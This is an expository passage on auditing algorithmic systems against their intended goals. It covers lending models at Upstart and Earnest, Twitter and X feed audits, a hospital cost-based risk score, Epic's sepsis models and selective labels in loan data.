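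These reports give outsiders an unusually detailed view of a commercial lending model, and they exist because Upstart agreed to cooperate. The public versions omit the formula for the error measure and the exact approval ratios, so readers can't tell how far below 0.90 the ratio for Black applicants was.

### Earnest's student loans

There is less public information about Earnest, a student lender. In July 2025 the company agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on the allegations.

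One allegation concerned the model that scored applications to refinance student loans. Until September 2017, its inputs included the average default rate at the applicant's college. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the legal text of the settlement, using this rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. Applicants who may never have missed a payment could score lower because other students had. The rate might still help to predict default, so developers who optimised only for accuracy would have a reason to keep it.

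The state also alleged that Earnest had designed a later model, at least in part, to copy earlier lending decisions. Until 2018 staff could overrule the refinancing model, and they sometimes gave better terms to people with jobs at top law firms. A model designed to copy such decisions also learns any prejudice in them, much as a diagnostic model trained on radiologists' findings learns to repeat their oversights.

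Some failures came from rules and procedures rather than from prediction. Until June 2023, a fixed rule refused every non-citizen without a green card before anyone assessed whether the applicant could repay. Staff explaining a refusal had to choose reasons from a menu that at times left out some of the educational inputs, so refusal letters sometimes gave the wrong reason. Applicants who received such a letter could not learn from it that their college had counted against them.

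The settlement requires Earnest to stop using college default rates and college rankings, test its models every year and keep records of how approved loans turn out. It sets no limit on approval gaps and doesn't specify how much accuracy Earnest should give up to reduce them. It also contains no approval rates, and the state agreed not to disclose Earnest's confidential information. The settlement is good evidence of what the state objected to and what Earnest agreed to change, but outsiders cannot judge the size of the harm from it.

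### The law on credit scoring

The three-step test describes American law as the monitor understood it in March 2024. Official guidance then held that a practice could be illegal if the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means, but neither regulators nor courts had set a numerical limit on how much accuracy the alternative could lose. Federal policy has since moved away from such cases. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* places the Earnest settlement among state actions that followed a reduction in federal enforcement. In November 2025 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The 2024 test is therefore not a reliable guide to federal requirements in late 2026. Massachusetts relied partly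 on the federal Act but also alleged that Earnest's practices were unfair under the state's consumer protection law.

European law focuses more on how a lender builds and uses a score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. EU data protection law has restricted such decisions since 2018. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also classes most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. After a transition period, providers of these systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias and make human oversight possible. The Act does not specify how much accuracy a lender should give up to narrow an approval gap.

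## Audits that compare feeds with what users say they want

Company records can show what a feed optimises, but seldom whether users want the posts it selects. Outside researchers can investigate this without the company's help by copying the posts in users' feeds and asking the users about each one.

### Twitter's feed in February 2023

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, a month before Twitter published part of its ranking code. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten latest posts from accounts they followed. A survey then showed them both sets in random order.

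Participants rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy each post's author seemed, and how the post made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see posts like it, answering yes, no or indifferent. For political posts, they judged how partisan the post was and whether it showed out-group animosity, meaning hostility towards the side its author opposed. The table shows how the posts chosen by the algorithm differed from the latest posts. The differences in points come from the supplement to a preprint with the same title by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023).

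| Measure (scale) | Difference in standard deviations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author (0 to 4) | +0.47 | +0.19 |
| Partisanship (0 to 2) | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Out-group animosity (0 or 1) | +0.24 | +0.03 |
| User wants such posts, all posts (−1 to 1) | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| User wants such posts, political posts only (−1 to 1) | −0.18 | −0.07 |

Standard deviations make it possible to compare measures that have different scales. Some people follow angrier accounts than others, so the average anger in a chronological feed varies from user to user. The standard deviation describes the size of that variation, which was about 0.40 points. If E is a user's average in the algorithm's feed and C is the same user's average in the chronological feed, then the effect for anger is

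$$\frac{\text{mean of } (E - C)}{\text{standard deviation of } C} = \frac{0.188}{0.40} \approx 0.47$$

The algorithm raised the anger expressed in posts by almost half a standard deviation between users. The absolute rise was small because most posts in either feed expressed little anger. Among political posts alone, the rise was 0.75 standard deviations. Users also felt worse about the opposing side after reading the algorithm's posts (−0.17 standard deviations). When the language model GPT-4 rated the posts' emotions and politics from their text, the results were similar.

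Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety from the posts the algorithm picked. The researchers had expected more happiness but less of the other three, since platforms choose algorithms that keep people coming back.

Users wanted the posts chosen by the algorithm slightly more than those in the chronological feed, which shows the latest posts. The difference was equivalent to two in every hundred answers changing from "indifferent" to "yes". For political posts, users preferred those in the chronological feed, by the equivalent of six or seven answers in a hundred. Being tired of politics does not explain this, because users rated political posts in the chronological feed about as highly as posts in general.

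The audit therefore found a mismatch for political posts, but not for the feed as a whole. Even so, a slight advantage over an unranked list is a modest result for a system that personalises every feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

### Re-ranking posts by users' answers

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked posts by what users said they wanted. For each user, they combined the posts from both feeds, about 18 without duplicates, and kept the ten the user said they most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. Nobody used this feed, and the analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance.

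The simulated feed, ranked by users' stated preferences, contained less anger, partisanship and hostility between political groups than Twitter's. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing posts by the other side, and hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed that gives people what they ask for could therefore be calmer but also reinforce their existing views. In contrast, an earlier study of Facebook by other researchers found that ranking by stated preference reduced how much people saw from their own racial or religious group.

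A small change to the rule avoided much of this problem. When the researchers broke ties by whether a post expressed out-group animosity, hostile posts became much rarer and users did not see more from their own side. Tie-breaking mattered because the answers were coarse. An average score of about 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 means that users said yes to at least about nine of the 18 posts, so many of the ten places depended on a choice between equally wanted posts. The new rule in effect added a missing term to the objective, and the feed still matched stated preferences almost as well.

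However, the pool of posts was tiny, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of it. Users might have welcomed polite posts from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. A platform choosing from thousands of posts could get a different result.

### Problems with the chronological baseline

Twitter's algorithm has already influenced what appears in users' chronological feeds. People tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and authors may learn to write the kind of post it promotes. Both effects would make the two feeds more alike, so comparing them could understate what the algorithm does over time.

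Chronological order is also biased towards accounts that post often. In Milli and colleagues' data, news organisations dominated the chronological feeds and lost the most exposure under the algorithm. Some of the increase in anger may therefore come from replacing news headlines with posts by individuals. The algorithm also included posts from accounts that users did not follow, so the comparison does not separate the effect of ranking from that of a wider choice of posts.

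The data also came from an unusual period, when Elon Musk was Twitter's new owner. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data by account, using equal numbers of left- and right-leaning users. Musk's posts appeared in the ranked feeds of 179 of the 376 users, but in the chronological feeds of only 94. Other accounts tended to gain visibility if Musk replied to or reposted them, or if they posted more agitating content. Right-leaning accounts gained more than others, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for such factors.

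The data cannot show whether Musk's posts gained because the models predicted engagement or for some other reason, so part of the gap between the feeds may have little to do with the engagement objective. Efstratiou and colleagues say their work describes what users saw and does not strictly estimate what the algorithm caused beyond users' own preferences.

The participants were also younger and more left-leaning than Twitter users in general, with 77% on the left. But Milli and colleagues found the increase in partisanship and animosity among both left- and right-leaning users, so the sample's political make-up is less likely to explain it.

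### Users' values and X's feed

The study of X users' values that 404 Media reported is *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, which Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues published in *PNAS* in August 2026. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and measured how important each considered 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list.

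A browser extension collected each user's algorithmic "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed. The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in "For You". Because they left out posts from accounts users didn't follow, their comparison isolates the effect of ranking better than the Twitter audit does, but it does not remove the algorithm's earlier influence on whom people follow.

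The researchers used rank correlations to compare users' values with those expressed in posts. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. Users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values that the algorithm amplified. The algorithm amplified posts expressing tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and demoted posts expressing caring and dependability.

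The result differed by party. The correlation with amplified values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second study, which the researchers ran as a check, it was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The claim that X's ranking works against users' values is therefore well supported only for Democrats.

These findings depend on how the researchers scored the posts. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 people to rate posts on each of the 19 values from 0 to 6, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 600 posts with unusually high agreement among raters. A second model adjusted the scores for each person using their answers to 25 test questions.

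The raters often disagreed. They all thought a post saying that not all disabilities are visible expressed equality, but they differed over whether it expressed humility. The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was 0.20, while the adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the ratings of the person they were meant to match. Both correlations are low partly because posts score zero on many values, so a small change in one score can reorder much of the list.

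Random scoring errors would tend to pull the main result towards zero, so they are unlikely to explain a negative correlation. Systematic error is a more serious worry because, for several values, people who held the value more strongly were also more likely to see it in other people's posts. Scores adjusted to each user could therefore make followed accounts look closer to that user's values than they are.

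### Likes, reposts and replies

Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in users' actions over the next 24 hours. The table shows how closely the values associated with each action matched users' own.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they replied to a more mixed set. In X's weights for August 2026, a reply counts ten times as much as a like. The researchers suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, which leads the algorithm to show them more such posts, prompting more replies.

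They have not tested this mechanism, and the evidence for it is thin. The 961 actions on posts with value scores came from only 149 participants. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would mean about 65 replies if that share applies to these actions. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* also overstates the evidence by saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement, went mostly to posts that matched users' values. The misalignment was slight and appeared only in Democrats' replies.

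The figures show that different kinds of engagement reflect different preferences. A feed trained only on reposts would probably fit users' stated values better than one that gives most weight to replies, although both would learn from behaviour.

### Stated interests and clicks in a news app

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, had access to a mobile news app's own records for January to June 2026 and so could compare the interests users had selected, the articles on their recommendation lists and the articles they opened. The system was in ordinary use, and Park did not change what it showed anyone.

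Of the 698 users with both a profile and clicks, 77% had selected the category they went on to read most. This figure is high partly because many people choose the same popular categories. When Park compared users' clicks with the interests of randomly chosen other users, the figure was still 62%.

Another measure compares the categories a user selected with the three they clicked most, dividing the number on both lists by the number on at least one. Suppose a reader selects politics, sport, technology and health, but mostly opens articles on politics, crime and celebrities. One of the six categories is on both lists, which gives a score of 0.17. The average in the app was 0.23, compared with 0.16 when Park shuffled the profiles. People's stated interests gave some indication of their main subject but missed much of what they read.

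On days when a user had a recommendation list, 11.3% of the articles they opened were on it, compared with 9.1% expected by chance. About 65% of all clicks came through the app's headline sections. Clicks may therefore reflect which stories the app displayed prominently as much as what readers wanted.

Clicks were also much less varied than recommendations. The largest category made up 69% of clicks but 37% of recommended articles. Part of this gap is an artefact, because someone who opens two articles can cover at most two categories. When Park compared equal numbers of clicks and recommendations for the 251 users with enough data, the share of each user's largest category was still about 7 percentage points higher among clicks.

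Park does not treat these gaps as failures of the recommender, since breaking news, habit or incomplete records could also produce them. The audit does not document a mismatch either, because the logs do not show whether readers were glad they had opened an article. It is useful as a warning against using clicks, recommendations or selected interests as substitutes for one another.

### Whether answers are a better standard than behaviour

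Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. Survey answers may not predict behaviour, and participants may give the answer they think researchers want.

The Twitter data offer some evidence that users answered honestly. If participants had mainly wanted to look fair-minded, they should have rejected hostile posts whichever side was the target. Yet the feed built from their answers contained about as many attacks on the other side as Twitter's own feed did. This evidence isn't decisive, because people may be comfortable admitting to contempt for their opponents.

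Experience at the platforms also suggests that survey answers contain useful information. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can improve user retention. Answers that were mere flattery would be unlikely to do so. But a consensus among practitioners is weaker evidence than published trials.

Users' behaviour can also present them in a flattering light. Reposts matched users' stated values best, but they are public, so people may choose them with an audience in mind. Time spent on a site is less affected by this, but it does not distinguish reading something good from joining an argument and regretting it. Researchers have used formal models of people with inconsistent preferences to study when such behaviour misleads a platform.

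The wording of the question also matters. The Twitter audit asked about a particular post the user had just read, which is close to the choice a feed has to make. Schwartz's values are guiding principles for life, and someone can care deeply about the welfare of others but open X to read about football. Similarly, someone who values security may not want to read a post complaining about crime, even if the post expresses that value.

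X's users did not notice the misalignment that Epstein and colleagues measured. The values they thought the algorithm amplified correlated slightly positively with their own, at 0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats. The researchers conclude that the misalignment is worse than people think, but a flaw in their measure may also explain the discrepancy.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a tool that lets users set how much weight each value should have in their feed. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds differed substantially from the engagement-ranked ones. Only longer experiments can establish whether people would be better off with these feeds after several weeks. Epstein, a co-author, warns in Stanford's account that such feeds could do little more than reflect people's tastes.

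## Audits that compare hospital risk scores with patients' health

Audits of feeds depend on users' answers, and people can dispute whether those answers are the right standard. Hospital records are firmer evidence because they include blood tests, blood pressure and diagnoses. Researchers who obtain a risk model's scores can compare them with these records to check whether patients with equal scores are equally ill.

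In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared patients' health with their risk scores from a commercial model used across the United States. Health systems and insurers used the scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses, more primary care appointments and better coordinated treatment. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year.

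### Equal scores and unequal illness

Most outside researchers have to guess how a commercial model works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, inputs, target and patients' later medical records from one large academic hospital. They had no contact with the model's maker until they finished their analysis. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured.

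The hospital scored its patients each year. It automatically put forward those above the 97th percentile for the programme and prompted doctors to consider it for those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had worse test results, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

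The model did not use race. It took the previous year's insurance claims and predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year, and it did this about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. If R is the score, C the cost and H the number of chronic conditions, the two findings are

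$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx \mathbb{E}[C \mid R, \text{White}] \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{White}]$$

Checking only the cost predictions would have revealed few problems. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used models, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

Both findings can be true because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work even when they have insurance, and that doctors may treat Black patients differently or Black patients may trust doctors less. The study does not establish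 how much each factor contributes.

### Two patients with the same four illnesses

In an invented example, patient A is White and patient B is Black, and both have the same four chronic conditions. B lives far from the clinic and cannot easily leave work, so she misses specialist appointments and goes to the emergency department twice.

| Care over one year | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
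| Primary care | $1,200 | $800 |
| Specialists | $2,400 | $800 |
| Medicines | $2,000 | $1,400 |
| Planned procedure | $2,400 | $0 |
| Emergency visits | $0 | $3,200 |
| Total | $8,000 | $6,200 |

A model that predicts costs perfectly gives A the higher score. If the programme takes patients with predicted costs above $7,000, A gets extra help and B does not. Suppose a third patient, C, is White, has only three of the conditions and sees doctors as easily as A does. C's care costs $6,200, the same as B's, so they get the same score although B is sicker.

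If each condition adds b dollars to a patient's costs and poor access to care reduces them by g dollars, patients with poor access have g/b more conditions than patients with good access at the same predicted cost. Here b and g are both $1,800, so the difference is one condition.

Changing the target changes the ranking. A model that predicts the number of chronic conditions ranks A and B equally, ahead of C, while one that predicts emergency spending ranks B first. This is label choice bias, and the person who causes it may simply have picked a convenient column in a claims database.

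### Retraining on a different target

To measure how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the roughly 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
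| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

By the usual measures, all three models found expensive and ill patients reasonably well. But the share of Black patients in the top group almost doubled from the first model to the last.

The study's best-known figure is larger and comes from a simulation. The researchers took the patients whom the original model put forward automatically and replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which would not be available when a model makes its predictions. The result is a good indication of how badly the score ranked patients by illness, but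 the 26.7% in the table is a more realistic guide to what a retrained model could achieve.

Doctors had the final say on most enrolments and did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

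After their analysis, the researchers contacted the maker, which repeated the work on its own national data for 3.7 million commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested a new target, an index that combined predictions of health and cost, while keeping the inputs and training procedure the same. With this target, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

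Some of that reduction was to be expected, since the new target included health and the measure of bias counted illnesses. The result is still strong evidence that the cost target caused most of the problem, because the target was the only thing that changed. However, the result came from stored records, not from patients receiving care. When the study appeared, the maker and the researchers were working together without payment on a better predictor, and putting it into use was still a goal.

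### Whether the sickest patients gain most

Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding the patients a care programme can help most means estimating what would happen to each patient with and without it, and that health systems avoid this difficulty by assuming that the neediest patients benefit most. The assumption is plausible, but the audit doesn't test it. Some very sick patients may have illnesses that better coordination cannot improve, while a moderately ill patient who keeps missing appointments might gain a great deal. The invented lender had the same problem, since a borrower's risk of default was a poor guide to how much a loan would help.

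Using cost as the target can also be defended, because the programme is partly meant to save money and patients with large bills ahead of them may offer the largest savings. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that such programmes do not reduce costs overall. The programmes mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. This is a reason to predict avoidable cost or illness instead. But to find out who benefits, a health system would have to offer the programme at random to patients with different scores and follow them.

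### Strokes that reach the record

Even when a model's target is an illness, that target can depend on who gets care. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, examined predictors of stroke in medical records. The strongest included an accidental injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy and sinusitis. The study was a research exercise, not a test of a model that a hospital used on patients.

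A breast lump or a blocked sinus probably doesn't cause strokes, but a record of either means that the patient went to a doctor, and often that the doctor ordered a test. A stroke also enters the record only if the patient seeks help, a doctor suspects a stroke and somebody codes the diagnosis. Someone who has a mild stroke and stays at home therefore counts as healthy. As a result, a model trained on these records to predict strokes is partly learning to predict who sees doctors.

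If a hospital used the model to decide whom to examine, it would order more tests for people who already get many and overlook those who rarely come in. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that, because health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, algorithms can reproduce and even magnify existing errors. The example is weaker evidence than the cost audit because, without an independent count of strokes, nobody can tell how many the records missed. Some of the odd predictors may also have a medical explanation. An accidental injury, for instance, could be a fall by someone already frail.

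The count of chronic conditions in the cost audit includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Black patients in that sample were sicker than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year against 4.9. If more of their illness went undiagnosed as a result, the true gap in health was larger than the measured gap.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early antibiotics and fluids improve survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital sets. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

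Accounts of the target used to train Epic's sepsis model differ, but in both of those cited here it recorded what hospitals did about sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher who tested the model says that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone. NHLBI, the American government's heart, lung and blood institute, describes the definition as based on sepsis-related treatment and care. The two accounts may refer to different parts of the label, one to which patients had sepsis and the other to when it began.

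In 2021 a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published a test of Epic's sepsis score on 27,697 patients. The team defined sepsis using criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Medicare instead of Epic's definition. Accuracy in this work is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The team found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Hospital Pharmacy Europe presents these figures as percentages of sepsis cases identified, which is a different measure.

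The Michigan researcher said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The model's low accuracy under a different definition does not show what it had learned instead. To investigate this, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used data from 77,582 hospital stays at the same medical centre, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They recorded when doctors first ordered a treatment or test that suggested they suspected sepsis, such as antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a blood lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then scored the model on progressively earlier predictions.

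| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance in the situation where an alert would be most useful, shown in the bottom row. A hospital that flagged patients at random would also find sepsis in about 5% of them.

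The model's inputs included antibiotics. Doctors often prescribe these when they suspect sepsis, so a prescription strongly predicts a sepsis diagnosis, but the doctor learns nothing from an alert triggered by the prescription. This is a shortcut in the sense used earlier. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that some of the data probably encoded clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally".

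Early predictions are also harder because less information is available. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 orders on file before the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 by the time they met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09 for the earlier predictions, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. Much of the Epic model's decline may therefore reflect the harder task, and the rest its reliance on doctors' behaviour. The orders are also an imperfect sign of suspicion, since doctors can order a lactate test for other reasons.

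Kamran and colleagues studied only one medical centre, but Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) got similarly discouraging results from two county emergency departments. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, they found that the alerts missed too many cases to be useful. Random alerts would have been about as good at not flagging patients without sepsis. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in different clinical workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. The model could improve outcomes even if it mostly detects clinicians' existing suspicions, because an alert may prompt a busy team to act sooner.

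### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a revised model that replaced the original formula, a form of logistic regression, with a large set of decision trees. Hospitals can now adjust the model using data from their own past patients. According to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Epic developed the revised model using Sepsis-3, a published clinical definition that requires signs of both infection and organ damage.

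*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, where the new version was in live use. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. It still scored between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before any order suggesting that doctors suspected sepsis. At Michigan, it scored 0.80 on this measure, while the original had scored 0.47 on a similar test. The new version's predictions therefore do much more than reflect what doctors already suspect. But Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original, compared with 95 on the new version.

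False alarms remain common. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. At Michigan, the researchers excluded 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count, which the model needs for reliable early scores.

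Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method of calculating a model's accuracy overstates it. That method uses only each patient's highest score, so it ignores many of the false alarms that staff would see during the stay. In 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, the new model had an AUROC of 0.86 when assessed per patient but 0.62 when assessed hour by hour, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. The study, a preprint, used the model without local adjustment, which may partly explain why Wong and colleagues obtained higher hour-by-hour figures of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. The hourly figure is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to respond to the latest alert.

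The new target still depends on doctors' decisions. Under Sepsis-3 as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as infected only if someone orders a culture and gives at least two doses of antibiotics. An untreated patient with sepsis is therefore counted as not having it, so these studies cannot show whether the model detects cases that doctors miss entirely. An alert could also lead a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then make the alert look correct. This effect is probably not large, because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched models. In the Boston study, the model ran silently, so its scores could not influence anyone, and its per-patient accuracy was still 0.86.

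Sepsis alerts may also come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read accounts of real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the onset of sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3. In the Boston study, the median alert came two hours before that onset, which would be about five hours late by the clinicians' standard. The survey used only eight cases, and recognising sepsis in a case description is easier than noticing it on a busy ward, so the seven hours may overstate how early doctors would act in practice. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts reduced deaths.

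## Loan records and what default prediction leaves out

Just as a sepsis label partly records what doctors did, a default label depends on how the lender defines default, what terms it sets and who gets a loan. Researchers can use loan records to study the effects of these choices and to compare default with the lender's profit.

### What counts as a bad loan

American lenders often rely on a general credit score, such as VantageScore 4.0. In *Credit Access in the United States* (2026), Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues explain that VantageScore predicts whether a person will fall at least 90 days behind on any account within the next two years. The FICO score also predicts 90-day delinquency. Under this definition, someone who always pays 80 days late is a better borrower than someone who leaves one bill unpaid for three months.

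Bakker and colleagues linked credit files to census and tax records for over 25 million people. Young adults had most often fallen behind on phone, television, electricity and gas bills, followed by medical bills. Among Black 30-year-olds, 36% had recent late payments on phone and utility bills or similar debts, compared with 15% on credit cards, 10% on car loans and almost none on mortgages. An unpaid phone bill is some evidence of how a person would handle a mortgage, but a mortgage lender that uses the credit score is relying on a proxy for mortgage repayment.

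Default is also an imperfect measure of whether people can afford to pay. Bakker and colleagues estimate that income and wealth explain at most 10% to 35% of the gaps in delinquency between people of different races, family backgrounds and home towns.

The loan's terms also affect whether the borrower defaults. Suppose someone borrows £290 and repays it in 24 equal weekly instalments. Each instalment is about £13 at an effective annual rate of 30%, and about £19 at 663%. The same borrower, with £15 a week to spare, would repay the loan at the lower rate and default at the higher one.

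A lender does not always lose money on a default. If the borrower at 663% stops paying after 16 weeks, the lender has already received £304 on a £290 loan, but the loan still counts as a default in the data. A borrower who repays everything in the first week counts as a success but earns the lender almost nothing. Neither default nor profit shows whether the person was wise to borrow.

### Applicants whose outcomes are missing

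A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. In an invented example, 200 applicants have almost no credit history. Staff interview them and approve the 40 who bring a letter from a steady employer, but don't record the letters in the database. Two of the 40 default. A model trained on the database then predicts a 5% default rate for people with little credit history.

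The lender then stops the interviews and approves everyone like them. If a quarter of the people it used to refuse would default, the true rate is

$$\underbrace{0.2 \times 0.05}_{\text{previously approved}} + \underbrace{0.8 \times 0.25}_{\text{previously refused}} = 0.21$$

The lender's records do not contain the 25% used in this calculation. They are compatible with any overall default rate from 1%, if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, to 81%, if all of them would have. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range. Testing the model on new cases would not expose the error either, because those cases also come from approved borrowers.

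Researchers can recover part of the missing information when a lender assigns applications to staff at random. Suppose two members of staff handle the applications. Of every 100 applicants, the stricter one approves 60, of whom 19 default, and the more lenient one approves 80, of whom 28 default. Both see similar people, so the 20 extra approvals account for the nine extra defaults. The applicants whose approval depends on who handles the application therefore default at a rate of 45%, compared with 32% for those the stricter person approves. The method assumes that the lenient person would approve everyone the stricter one does, and it gives no information about the 20 people both would refuse.

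Another approach is to look at how rejected applicants repaid their other debts, such as car loans, as Blattner and Nelson (2021) did for mortgages in *How Costly is Noise*. Among approved applicants, default on other loans was a good predictor of mortgage default. But this doesn't help with people who have no other loans, and lenders often know least about them.

### Loan examiners judged on early default

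Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, used the random assignment of applicants to human examiners to study a high-cost lender in the United Kingdom. The examiners, not a model, made the lending decisions. The data cover 45,507 first-time applicants and 254 examiners from 2012 to 2014. The average first loan was £290 for five and a half months, at an annual rate of 663%.

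Each branch assigned applicants to examiners in rotation, and immigrants usually saw an examiner of the same background. Examiners could approve or refuse a loan but not change its terms. Their bonuses rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. The lender did not reward them for long-run profit, which would have been hard with staff turnover of 62% over six months.

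Early default was a poor guide to that profit. Repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit. Although 35% of first loans ended in default, the average borrower paid the lender £267 more than they had borrowed across all their loans, before operating costs. After a month in good standing, borrowers could top up their loan to the original amount, and 44% of them did.

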